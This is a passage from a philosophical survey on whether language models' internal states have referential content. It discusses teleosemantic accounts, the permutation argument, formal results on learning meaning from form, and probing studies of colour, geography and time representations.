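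The second condition is harder to satisfy. Training is plausibly a kind of selection, because it strengthens patterns of activation that improve the model's score and weakens those that worsen it, and Shea's version of teleosemantics allows learning to play the role of evolution. But the condition also depends on what training selects for. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from any ultimate functions that prediction serves. Success at predicting the next token depends only on text, so a state represents something beyond text only if it also has a function whose success depends on the world.

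They think that post-training can supply such a function. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers only for factual accuracy. A method called direct preference optimisation then adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. States that carry information about the facts help the model produce preferred answers, and training preserves them because they carry that information.

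Grindrod objects that such training contributes little to what makes language models impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether they have content. But a system can have content without performing impressively. Edge-detecting cells, for example, do very little and still represent edges. The premise is also less accurate now, since fine-tuning contributes much more to what models can do than it used to.

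Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about pretraining. They suggest that prediction alone may sometimes select for states that track the world, most plausibly in narrow domains such as board games, where tracking the position may be the most efficient way to predict the next move.

### A state that tracks capital cities

Suppose researchers find a pattern of activations that is strong at the last token of "Canberra" and "Paris" and weak for "Sydney" and "Lyon". Only 2 per cent of the cities they test are national capitals, but 90 per cent of those that produce a strong activation are. The pattern carries information about which cities are capitals, and the causal link runs through what people have written about the cities, so the first condition is met.

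In a model that has only been pretrained, training kept the state because it reduced surprisal, for instance by helping to predict "embassy" after "Canberra". In most text, the cities that writers call capitals are the actual capitals, so most of the training data can't favour a state that tracks which cities are capitals over a state that tracks which cities writers call capitals. The two differ when writers make mistakes. If one writer in ten completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", and the rest with "Canberra", a model that copies these proportions has an average surprisal of about 0.47 bits. A model that gives "Sydney" only one chance in a thousand is closer to the truth, but its average surprisal is higher, at about 1 bit.

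This suggests that pretraining selected the state for information about what people write, and for information about capitals only to the extent that the facts explain the writing. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the most efficient way to predict the text might be to have one state that tracks real capitals and another that adjusts for common mistakes. The first state could then have the function of tracking capitals even before post-training. Finding out whether a particular model works this way would take empirical evidence beyond its surprisal.

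Now suppose developers train the model further, using judges who check each answer against an atlas. The judges prefer "Canberra" every time, so answering "Sydney" one time in ten now lowers the model's score. The state that separates Canberra from Sydney survives because it helps the model give the right answer, so its function now plausibly concerns capitals. If it were strongly active for Sydney, it would be misrepresenting Sydney as a capital, however many writers had made the same mistake.

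The state didn't need to originate in post-training to get a function from it, because natural selection can also give a trait a function by preserving it. But post-training must have affected the state in some way. If the judges never saw an answer that depended on which cities are capitals, the state may have survived only because nothing disturbed it, and its function would be whatever pretraining had given it.

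Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that an internal state has content only if it has the right history, no matter how complex it is or how well it works. Two models with identical weights could therefore differ in what their states represent, if only one of them had acquired those weights through training for accuracy. A researcher who had the weights but no record of the training could show that a state carries information about capitals and influences the answers, but not that it represents capitals.

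### Recorded lives, images and bodies

In their 2023 draft, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider whether adding sensory data would help if text is too indirect a link to the world. They imagine a brain implant called a sensorigraph, which perfectly records everything a person senses and every movement they make. Doctors fit millions of babies with the implant and collect a lifetime of data from each. Engineers cut the recordings into short clips, perhaps five seconds long, and train a neural network to predict each clip from those before it. Given a few minutes of someone's life, this "S-model" can continue it with sights, sounds, speech and movements that nobody could tell from a real recording.

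The S-model would link the word "dog" to barking, fur and the movement of throwing a stick, so it would have much richer sensorimotor grounding than a language model. But it would also learn by predicting the next item in a stored sequence, and it would never encounter a dog. Anyone who denies that a language model's states refer because the model has no direct contact with the world should therefore say the same of the S-model. Those who think the S-model's states could be about dogs need a different objection to language models.

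The thought experiment works against the view that a model only needs richer data. It is weaker against Harnad, who requires a system to act on the things its words name and can say that neither model qualifies. It also leaves room to accept indirect links but still think that text loses too much, because a recording of a dog depends on the dog in far more detail than a sentence does.

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. Neither is necessary if a text-only model can meet both conditions through training for accuracy. To show that images aren't sufficient, they discuss CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with their captions. Its training rewarded only correct matches, and they doubt that this selected for states that track anything beyond the matching task. When engineers instead attach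 an image network to an existing language model, the combined system keeps whatever referential grounding the language model already had and gains links between words and images.

Their example of a body is SayCan, a robot system in which a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps. Nobody trained that language model on whether the apple arrived, so the robot's successes played no part in selecting the model's states. Some newer robotics models do learn from combinations of perception and action, so a body does play a part in selecting their states. On this account, grounding depends on training, and a text-only chatbot trained for accuracy could be better grounded than a model with a camera.

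### Approval, text and truth

If all the judges believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the same training would make "Sydney" more likely, so one could say that it selects for whatever judges approve of, and that truth matters only when the judges happen to know it. Cojocariu makes a version of this objection, arguing that the judge compares the model's text with her own beliefs and the model receives only a number. He concludes that the model borrows its connection to the world from the judge. A frog gets its feedback without a judge, since it goes hungry if its detector responds to shadows instead of flies.

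A defender of teleosemantics can answer that selection always works through intermediate steps. Evolution acted on frogs through how many offspring they left, but philosophers take the detector to represent the feature of the environment that explains why having it helped, rather than offspring. The atlas-checking judges approved "Canberra" because Canberra is the capital, so their approval was one step in a process that depended on that fact.

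This answer works only where judges are reliable. If they can't check a claim and tend to reward a confident tone, answers win because of their tone. Whether a state refers should therefore vary within the same model. Some training also bypasses human judges, for example when a computer runs a program the model has written and checks the result.

Even when the objection succeeds, it changes what a state refers to but doesn't show that the state refers to nothing. A state that training selected for predicting a judge's approval would be about the judge, who is also part of the world, and one selected for predicting text would be about text. The objection therefore threatens only the claim that a model's states are about the things its words name.

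### How definite the content is

Philosophers have long disagreed about what a frog's detector represents. "Fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing" all fit its history, because in the ponds where frogs evolved the same objects were usually all three. The state for capital cities is ambiguous in a similar way. The Dutch parliament and most foreign embassies are in The Hague, but the capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam. If the state is strong for The Hague and weak for Amsterdam, it may misrepresent which city is the capital, or it may correctly represent which city is the seat of government.

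Unusual cases can rule out some descriptions. A researcher could test other countries where the capital and the seat of government differ, and check whether the judges ever penalised an answer that confused the two. But if two descriptions agree on every case that affected training, the history of selection gives no basis for choosing between them. This is a problem for teleosemantics in general, so it is a reason to deny content to language models only if it is also a reason to deny content to frogs.

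Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that a model's states track features of the world that no human concept matches, since its training history is very unlike an animal's. The state for capitals might respond to cities whose names are used in news reports to mean a government, as in "Canberra denied the claim", with some adjustment for how often a city hosts summits. English has no word for this category. Such a state could still have content and be wrong, but describing it as a representation of capitals would be only roughly accurate.

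This is consistent with the position but would weaken it considerably. If most of a model's content were alien in this way, its states could be grounded in the world without being about dogs, cities or wars as people think of them. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the right theory of content for neural networks may differ substantially from the theories philosophers built for animals. They want such a theory to separate content from mere correlation, explain error and help predict what happens when researchers intervene on a state.

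### Reference as a profile

These examples assume that one state stands for one thing. The physicist Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that reference doesn't work this way in people or in models. One person who hears "Paris" may think of the Louvre, another of a childhood holiday and a third of the 2015 terrorist attacks, yet they can still talk to each other about Paris. The usual metaphor of a word "hooking onto" an object leaves out this variety because it suggests a single link between the two.

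Rhee thinks this works because each speaker has a "referential profile", an organised set of abilities that converge on the city. Someone with a profile for Paris can describe the city, recognise when others are talking about it, draw inferences about it, accept corrections and avoid confusing it with Paris, Texas. Context determines which parts of the profile become active. Two speakers' profiles need only overlap enough for the speakers to correct each other and stay on the same subject.

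A model can't inherit anyone's memories of Paris, but Rhee argues that it can inherit the traces that such profiles leave in language. He describes a causal chain that runs from the world to human practices, then to text, to the model's parameters and finally to its activations and output. To show how the traces enter the parameters, he looks at how pretraining adjusts the score *z* that a model gives to each candidate for the next token. If *L* is the error and *p*(*v*) is the probability that the model gave to token *v*, then

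∂*L*/∂*z*ᵥ = *p*(*v*) − 1 for the token that came next, and *p*(*v*) for every other token.

Suppose the model gives "France" a probability of 0.7 after "Paris is the capital of", and gives "Texas" 0.02. If "France" comes next, the two values are −0.3 and 0.02. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its value, raising the score of "France" and slightly lowering that of "Texas". Every prediction therefore adjusts the scores of the whole vocabulary at once. Over many sentences, these adjustments spread the relations between Paris, France, the Louvre and Texas across many weights that are also used for other cities. For this reason, Rhee expects no single weight or activation to stand for Paris.

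If he's right, the state for capital cities is only one part of the profiles of several hundred places, so it's a mistake to ask whether that state alone refers to Paris. His account also explains a common mistake, in which a model writes fluently about the wrong Paris because the context has activated the wrong profile.

It does less to explain why the profile is a profile of Paris. Pretraining would still raise the score of "Sydney" whenever a writer had made that mistake. Rhee can point to the causal chain, as Coelho Mollo and Millière do for their first condition, but he still needs something like their second condition to say when a profile is wrong about the city and not just unlike the text. He claims only that models may have a "derivative" form of reference, which depends on human practice. His proposal is best read as an account of where in the network a referring state would be,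 and it suggests looking for patterns spread across many activations.

### Which part of the system bears the content

Looking inside a single network may not be enough to find what bears content, because many AI systems now combine one or more language models with a search tool, a store of notes and a program that decides which to call next. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the bearer of content in such a system is the underlying model, a planning module, the temporary state of the whole system or a loop of tool use that extends over time.

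Such a system might have to book a flight to the capital of Kazakhstan when the underlying model's internal state favors Almaty, the capital until 1997. A search returns a page that names Astana, and the system saves "Astana" in its notes and books the right flight. If the bearer of the representation is the underlying model, the system contains a false representation of Almaty as the capital that happened to do no harm, but if the bearer is the whole system, it represented the capital correctly.

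Teleosemantics suggests dividing the question by asking what each part was selected for. Training may have given the model's state its function. People wrote the web page for other people, so its content doesn't depend on the system. The saved note is more difficult because it is a few seconds old and hasn't itself been selected for anything. It could still inherit a function from the process that produced it, if developers had trained the model to save notes that lead to successful bookings. In the same way, a bee's dance can represent the location of a flower patch that no earlier bee visited.

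Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a theory for AI systems may need to be modular, with different components acquiring content through different histories. This seems right, but it means that whether "the model" refers is a less well-defined question than it looks, because two products could use the same language model and differ in what they represent.

### Grounding as a living thing's encounter with the world

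Cojocariu thinks all these proposals locate grounding in the wrong place. When a cat hunts a mouse, its whole body adjusts to the mouse's position and speed, and the mouse matters to it. He calls this connection "basic grounding" and, following the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, denies that it involves representations that could be true or false. A child builds the same kind of connection to cats by meeting them one at a time, from a particular place and with feelings such as delight or fear. The word "cat" later attaches to this connection.

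Cojocariu writes {CAT} for this personal pattern of experience and ⟨cat⟩ for the public pattern of how people use the word. On his account, reference is the learned coordination between the two. Text can transmit only ⟨cat⟩, so a language model lacks {CAT}. It also can't derive {CAT} from ⟨cat⟩, because the experience has to come first. Adding a camera wouldn't help a model that still learned from huge batches of data in parallel.

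He accepts that training is a real form of selection and that a causal chain connects fires to a model's weights. But he distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. A frog's fly detector becomes active when a fly crosses its field of view and stops when the fly leaves. No fire controls a model's state for "fire" in this way. He thinks teleosemanticists took such coupling for granted because every animal they studied had it.

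Coupling is too strict a condition to place on each separate representation, since nobody is coupled to Peano or Napoleon. Cojocariu can answer that people who think about Napoleon are coupled to plenty of other things, and that their words for those things support the rest of their words. This is close to Harnad's argument that some words have to be learned directly. Coelho Mollo and Millière would agree that the chain has to start with someone in contact with the world, but they see no reason why that person has to be the individual who ends up with the representation.

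Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. Gravity there is 0.38 of Earth's and the air outside is too thin to survive in, so the settlers gradually change how they use "heavy" and "outside". The model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air. Cojocariu compares it to a map of Earth carried to Mars. The comparison shows that the model's states don't keep up with its surroundings unless someone supplies new information. But even on Mars, a map of Earth is still about Earth, which is why it's a bad guide there. The example therefore somewhat supports the view that the model's states are about the world its training text described.

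He also infers that no test conducted in language could distinguish a grounded system from one that was merely good enough with words, and that better methods for studying a model's internal states wouldn't help. He reports that models cluster sentences about encounters, such as "the dog jumped onto the couch", more tightly than general statements, such as "dogs are social animals". He interprets this as a trace of the writers' experience. Coelho Mollo and Millière could describe the same clusters as information about the world that training preserved, so the finding doesn't favour either side.

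The remaining disagreement is over whether a function must serve the needs of the system that has it. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, asks how a language model differs from an industrial controller whose settings engineers have adjusted until it works. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, the two may differ only in degree, and some of the controller's states may represent temperature or pressure. Finding this absurd is a reason to add a requirement like Cojocariu's, that something must be at stake for the system itself. Those who accept it can say that a chatbot's states refer to capital cities, but they will have to admit that reference in this sense is a modest achievement.

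## Whether relations among words can fix what they mean: formal results

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) look for meaning in how a model's current states relate to each other, whereas accounts based on chains of use or histories of selection look for it in the model's past. They hold that a concept gets most of its meaning from its relations to other concepts, a view philosophers call conceptual role theory. If they are right, a model that has learned how "dog" relates to "pet", "bark" and "leash" already has much of what "dog" means. Part of this claim can be studied mathematically by asking exactly how much a complete set of relations determines.

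### Meaning as a role

Piantadosi and Hill's main example is the postage stamp. Most stamps are small pieces of paper, but people can easily imagine a country with glass stamps, a stamp larger than a house for very large packages, or intelligent ants that use pheromones as stamps. Nobody has considered all these referents in advance, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the referents can't determine the concept. The cases share a role, in that someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, people immediately knew they could use them to buy stamps.

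Other examples make reference look even less important. Most people can't say what forces and masses ultimately are, but "force equals mass times acceleration" still means something to them. "Perpetual motion machine" has a meaning even though no such machine could exist. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, which matters for some words and not for others. On this view, Bender and Koller's octopus has some parts of the role of "coconut" but lacks others, such as what coconuts look like.

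They think text can teach these roles because people's concepts shaped what people wrote. A learner can work backwards from the writing to the concepts, much as one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the Moon's motion. They also cite AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins and often arranges a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although its data included no zinc ions.

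Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, list several difficulties for the theory that a word's role determines its meaning. If every relation contributes to meaning, changing one belief could change the meaning of every word. The philosopher Ned Block, who developed an influential version of the theory, also required roles to connect sensory input with behaviour, and a language model has neither in any straightforward sense. Finally, it is hard to work out from a word's role when a sentence containing it would be true.

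### Swapping the referents

That last difficulty also affects Piantadosi and Hill's further claim that someone who has the right relations among concepts can use them to determine what a word refers to. Suppose Ann, Bea and Cleo are sitting at a round table, with Bea on Ann's left, Cleo on Bea's and Ann on Cleo's. A text records this using three names and one relation, "has on her left". If the names shift by one seat, so that "Ann" refers to Bea, "Bea" to Cleo and "Cleo" to Ann, then "Ann has Bea on her left" means that Bea has Cleo on her left, which is true. Every other sentence built from these names and this relation also stays true or false as before. Someone who had only the text couldn't tell which assignment of names was right.

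This example depends on the symmetry of the table. Suppose the text instead records that Ann is older than Bea and Bea is older than Cleo. As long as "is older than" keeps its meaning, no reassignment of the names works, because each person has a different place in the order. But a learner with only the text doesn't know what "is older than" means either. If that can change too, there are again several ways to make every sentence true:

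| Reading | "Ann" | "Bea" | "Cleo" | "is older than" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Ann | Bea | Cleo | is older than |
| Reversed | Cleo | Bea | Ann | is younger than |
| Shuffled | Bea | Ann | Cleo | links Bea to Ann, Bea to Cleo and Ann to Cleo |

The same method works for any number of objects. Let π be a reassignment that gives each object exactly one replacement, and let *R* be the set of pairs that the relation word originally linked. The new reading links the replacements of those pairs, so

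(π(*x*), π(*y*)) ∈ π(*R*) if and only if (*x*, *y*) ∈ *R*.

Every simple sentence keeps its truth value, and so does every sentence built from simple ones using "and", "not", "some" and "all". With three objects there are six such readings, and with ten there are more than 3.6 million.

Hilary Putnam used this argument against metaphysical realism, the view that the world is as it is regardless of how anyone thinks of it. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* describes a version in which "cat" might turn out to apply to cherries. The mathematician Max Newman had raised a related objection to Bertrand Russell's view that people know only the structure of the physical world. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), Newman argued that a large enough collection of things has any structure you like, provided that any set of pairs can count as a relation. To say only that the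 world has a certain structure is therefore to say almost nothing about it except how many things it contains.

### What could settle the reference

Asymmetry rules out some of the alternatives, and real text has plenty of it. A common word has so many relations to other words that it could rarely swap places with one of them the way Ann can with Bea at the table. This may help explain why researchers can partly match the internal relations of text models with those of vision models. But such a match relies on the vision model, whose states already have some connection to images. Asymmetry within the text can't fix what the words mean if they can all change their meanings together.

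The philosopher David Lewis answered Putnam that some relations are more natural than others, and that the correct reading favours them. This rules out the shuffled reading, because its relation is just a list of pairs, unless the list happens to match a natural relation such as "is taller than". It doesn't rule out the reversed reading, since "is younger than" is as natural as "is older than". A longer text would make the reversal harder to maintain, because "older" also occurs with words like "retired" and "grandmother", which would need natural replacements too. But a text can't establish naturalness by including the sentence "'Older' stands for a natural relation", because that sentence could also be reinterpreted. A learner would need a preference for natural relations that it didn't get from reading about them.

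Causal links could also settle the reference. The name "Ann" is in the text because of Ann, and for an externalist this can connect the name to her even if no sentence mentions the connection. Putnam thought a theory of causation would only add more words to reinterpret. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* explain, specifying how to interpret a language isn't merely adding sentences to it. The notes also report that Putnam eventually rejected his own argument.

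So the permutation argument allows that a model's words have referents, but it shows that something besides the relations among the words must then fix them. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this for "justice", which has no obvious referent. It is harder to accept for "dog", because a role that fits dogs and cherries equally well leaves out something most people would count as part of the word's meaning.

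Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, proposes that a system's use of its internal relations can pick out the right correspondence. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy, but the match would not help explain how the frog catches flies. Williams therefore requires that the system's processing respond to the internal relation and that its success at some task depend on how well that relation matches the outside one.

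Some evidence suggests that models can meet the first condition. Williams cites an experiment in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick extracted the vector that a model added when it answered "Warsaw" to a question about Poland's capital. Adding the same vector in other contexts moved the model from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

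The second condition is harder to assess because word statistics have a structure similar to the world's, so a model might succeed by matching the statistics alone. As with Canberra and Sydney, the answer depends on whether the model's task is to predict text or to get the facts right. Williams, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, looks to the model's training to decide which task it has, and considers it an open empirical possibility that text-only models represent the world.

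### What a learner can recover from assertions

Even if text can't settle what words refer to, it might reveal which expressions mean the same thing. Bender and Koller argued that a learner who saw all the Java code on a large website, but never saw it run, couldn't learn what the programs do. Their critics pointed out that programmers also write tests. The assertion in "x = 3; assert x == 3" stops the program if x doesn't equal 3. Since programmers usually write tests they expect to pass, the assertion is a clue that "x" and "3" have the same value there. "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" gives a similar clue in English.

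Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied how much a learner could get from such clues under ideal conditions. In their model, an assertion is the answer to a question about two expressions *e* and *e*′ in a context κ:

assertion(*e*, *e*′ | κ) = 1 if *e* and *e*′ have the same value in κ, and 0 otherwise.

The learner can make any finite number of these queries before producing a representation of each expression. It emulates the language if a second program, which can't make queries, can always use the representations to decide correctly whether two expressions have the same value in a given context.

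Emulation doesn't require the learner to identify the values. In a language of sums, the learner could represent 2+6 and 4+4 as "blue" and 1+1 as "green", as long as it always gave expressions with equal values the same colour. The referents could therefore still be swapped even when emulation succeeds.

Merrill and colleagues' first theorem shows that emulation is possible for every language in which an expression has the same value in every context where it can occur, a property they call strong transparency. The proof gives a procedure in which the learner goes through every possible string in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each one equals the target expression. It represents the expression by the position of the first match. The first match for both 2+6 and 4+4 is 8, so both are represented by the position of 8. The search always ends, because it eventually reaches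 the expression itself. Since context doesn't affect values, expressions with the same representation have the same value everywhere.

A language with variables is not transparent, because "x" can be 3 in one program and 5 in another. The second theorem shows that emulation can be impossible without transparency. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages that differ only in a hidden number *M*, which may be infinite. Each program contains a function that checks whether a visible number *n* is less than *M*, and the learner must represent the function well enough to tell when its value is "True".

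If *M* is infinite, the function is true for every *n*. Suppose the learner stops after testing numbers up to 1,000,000. It would have received the same answers if *M* had been 1,000,001, so it produces the same representations in both cases. But when *n* is 1,000,001, the function is true in the language where *M* is infinite and false in the language where *M* is 1,000,001. The representations must therefore be wrong for one of the two languages.

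This proof depends on an unlimited range of candidates for *M* and on the ban on errors. If no program used a number above a million, about 20 questions would be enough, since each could halve the remaining range. Emulation can also succeed for a language without transparency if the language is finite, because a learner could memorise it. The theorem also shows less about grounding than it first appears to, because a learner that could run the programs and see what they printed would get the same true-or-false answers, and no finite number of runs would reveal that *M* was infinite.

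Real text doesn't meet the conditions of the first theorem either. English words such as "she" change their referents with context, and a model can't choose its queries during pretraining. Writers also disagree, and Merrill and colleagues consider a version of the problem in which the learner can infer from an assertion only that at least one writer regards two expressions as equal. Even infinitely many such assertions don't always determine whether the expressions have the same value.

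*Entailment semantics can be extracted from an ideal language model* (2022), which Mandelkern and Linzen cite, gives a more favourable result. If writers avoid adding sentences that already follow from what they have said, a perfect model of their text would contain information about which sentences follow from which. Real writers often do add such sentences, for instance when they summarise or explain.

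### Training models on a small logic

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested whether ordinary training achieves what the first theorem allows. They generated about 819 million training sequences in a transparent logic containing only T (true), F (false), "and", "or" and "not". A typical sequence was (T and F) = (F or F). No equation had a bare T or F on either side, so the data never directly included the value of a sentence. They then trained a small model with GPT-2's design to predict the next token.

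A probe predicted from the model's activations whether two new sentences had the same value, and it was right 98.8 per cent of the time. With an untrained network, it performed at chance. Without a probe, the trained model gave the higher probability to the correct completion of an equation in 97 per cent of cases.

These results required unusually helpful training data, which English text is not guaranteed to provide. When the training set contained only equations of the form *a* = *b*, the probe's accuracy was 50.5 per cent. It rose to 92.7 per cent when Wu and colleagues added *a* = *a* and *b* = *b* for each equation, and to 98.8 per cent when they also added *b* = *a*.

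To see what happens without transparency, they changed "not" so that it could reverse the meaning of T or F elsewhere in the sentence. The probe's accuracy fell to 79.9 per cent. A second model, which learned by filling in gaps instead of predicting the next token, did worse. Its score on completing equations fell from 95.4 per cent to 50.4 per cent, about chance.

The near-perfect scores in the transparent logic don't weaken the permutation objection. If T meant false, F meant true, "and" meant *or* and "or" meant *and*, every equation in the training data would still be true. Wu and colleagues also generated T as often as F and "and" as often as "or", so the frequencies don't favour either reading. Piantadosi and Hill hold that a symbol means *and* only if it combines with the symbols for true and false in the right way. In this logic, that condition can't distinguish *and* from *or* until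 something else settles which symbol means true.

Wu and colleagues tested English sentences about beliefs and desires. Lois Lane can believe that Superman is a hero without believing that Clark Kent is, even though they are the same person. Similarly, "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" differs in meaning from "She wants to meet the first person in space", whereas "He speaks Lao" is equivalent to "He speaks the official language of Laos". A probe separated the two kinds of pair perfectly using the activations of GPT-2-XL and BERT-large, but it could have relied on verbs such as "wants". When every sentence contained both kinds of clause, so that the verbs no longer distinguished the pairs, accuracy was 50.4 per cent for GPT-2-XL and 51.0 per cent for BERT-large.

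Wu and colleagues conclude that these two models can't fully emulate the meaning of English. Their conclusion is reasonable for those models, although a different probe might have found something that theirs missed. It is weak evidence about current models, which are far larger and have had extensive post-training. In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues found signs that models could learn the distinction if trained directly on meaning after pretraining.

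### A diagram with a missing arrow

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, approach grounding through category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes systems as objects connected by arrows. They compare how a person and a model get from a question to claims about the world. The person consults human writing and interprets it. The model's route is longer:

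question → prompt → trained model → output text → claims about the world

An answer is sound if the person could have drawn every claim in it from reliable writing. Someone who asks what plants need for photosynthesis could learn that they need light, carbon dioxide and water. An answer that mentions only light and carbon dioxide is sound but incomplete, and one that adds soil is unsound. A refusal counts as sound because it makes no claims.

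Two features of the diagram support the conclusion about grounding. A separate arrow, standing for experience, leads directly from the person to the world, and the model has no such arrow. The last arrow in the model's route stands for the user's interpretation of the output. Floridi and colleagues conclude that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem instead of solving it, by using text by people who had already connected words to things. They say the same of models that receive images or control robots, because pixels and sensor readings are also representations. They reply to Piantadosi and Hill that human conceptual roles rest on perception and on the practice of giving reasons, and that a model learns only the patterns these leave in text.

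The diagram represents this position but doesn't prove it. Floridi and colleagues assign the last arrow to the user from the start, while Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some of the model's states have content before anyone reads the output. Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition also relies on the text's causal dependence on the world, but the diagram has no arrow from the world to the text. The definition of soundness doesn't use the experience arrow. Neither does a person who looks up photosynthesis, since that route also goes from a question through text to claims. The mathematics gives a clear standard for reliable answers, but the case about grounding depends on the accompanying philosophical arguments.

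Harnad agrees that the models are ungrounded but calls the experience arrow "a pale abstraction" of what grounding requires, because it leaves out the ability to act on things. He would therefore accept a robot with human-scale abilities as grounded. Floridi and colleagues leave open whether a sufficiently sophisticated robot could qualify, but they doubt that any system can ground its own symbols while it merely processes representations of its surroundings. Harnad's requirement is easier to test, since it concerns what the robot can do. The permutation argument gives no reason to prefer either requirement to a causal chain through other people's writing, because such a chain also goes beyond relations among words.

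## Comparing models with human concepts and with vision

A text-only model has no visual input. If its vector for "red" is still closer to its vector for "orange" than to its vector for "blue", its colour words are arranged in a way that resembles the colours people see, and that resemblance needs an explanation. The resemblance alone can't rule out every way of swapping what the words refer to, but it could show that a large body of text contains more information about the world than a dictionary seems to.

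### Colour words

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, looked for this likeness in three early text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They used colour-naming data from 51 speakers of American English, who had each named 330 coloured chips. Each chip has a position in CIELAB, a space with axes for lightness, green to red, and blue to yellow. Distances in this space correspond to how different two colours look. Abdou and colleagues gave each of the 18 most common colour terms, such as "violet", the average position of all the chips that people called by that name.

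Abdou and colleagues put each colour term into 366 simple sentences about objects such as fans and skirts and averaged the model's activations. They then ranked all 153 pairs of terms by similarity, once using the activations and once using CIELAB. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. BERT's best layer scored 0.24, which means that for two pairs of colours picked at random, the rankings agreed about 62 per cent of the time on which pair was more alike. When they shuffled the colour positions among the words, no significant correlation remained.

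Abdou and colleagues also ran much simpler systems through the same tests. FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector learned from the words that occur near it, scored 0.23. Statistics of which words occur within three places of a colour term scored 0.17. In a second test, which used a formula fitted to predict CIELAB positions, the language models did somewhat better, but the simple systems again came close. They describe large-scale pretraining as markedly better, which seems too strong given these margins. Most of the likeness is already present in the statistics of colour words, so finding it in a model is stronger evidence about text than about the model.

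Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, asked whether a model could use such structure. They showed models what a word like "left" means in a small grid written as text, then tested them on a related word, such as "right", for which they had given no examples. The largest model handled several of these new words. Patel and Pavlick suggest that text-only models may learn enough conceptual structure that a little more data could ground them. But the grid was itself text, so the model learned to connect one description with another.

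### Place and date

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract an actual map. They ran 39,585 place names, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", through Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They then fitted a linear probe to these activations. If the table *A* holds the activations for every place and the table *Y* holds the true latitudes and longitudes, then fitting the probe means finding the weights *W* that minimise

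‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖².

The first term is the probe's squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for a probe with thousands of weights to memorise the places, and λ sets the penalty's strength.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested the probe on places they had not used to fit it. They scored it with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average location. For the largest Llama-2 model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world but only 0.36 for places within New York City. Probes for dates reached 0.84 for the years historical figures died and 0.75 for the dates of news headlines. More flexible probes did hardly any better.

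A score of 0.91 doesn't establish that the model has a map. Suppose the activations recorded only which country a place is in, with one number for "in Chile", another for "in Norway" and so on. A probe could multiply each number by the latitude of that country's centre and score well, but it would have learned those latitudes from the coordinates the researchers trained it on, not from the model. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training and then had the probe place that country's towns. For each town, they measured the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to the town's true location than the town's own predicted position was. Random guessing would give 0.5. The share rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out, so the probe got worse but still did much better than chance. It tended to put the missing country in the right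 direction from the others but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark treat this as weak evidence that the model learned spatial features, because the activations might still record a hierarchy of regions instead of positions.

A good probe score also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. A model asked which of two cities is further north might rely on a memorised sentence, while the latitudes encoded in its activations have no effect on the answer. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore looked for individual neurons sensitive to place or time. In one experiment, they fixed a neuron that tracks release dates at various values and had the model complete a sentence stating that a song, film or book "was written in 19…". Changing the neuron's value could change the predicted decade for all three works. This is causal evidence, but one neuron and three titles are a narrow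 basis for conclusions about the model's representations of place or time as a whole.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) adds a control that the original experiment lacked. It used fixed word vectors, which involve no layers and no context, and found that probes could recover coordinates from these too. Many individual words contribute to this result, although none of them states a coordinate. Names of places further south tend to have vectors closer to those for "madagascar", "australians" and "dengue", and closeness to some words correlates with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains this mathematically. If a continuous hidden quantity drives which words occur together, a linear probe can recover it from word vectors. Latitude could well be such a quantity, since it affects a place's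 climate, crops, diseases and neighbours.

We should therefore expect probing to succeed on any system that has learned which words occur near which. Such a system does contain information about the Earth, but a table of word counts contains some of it too, and the table seems no more likely to represent anything than a tree ring does.

### Human ratings of words

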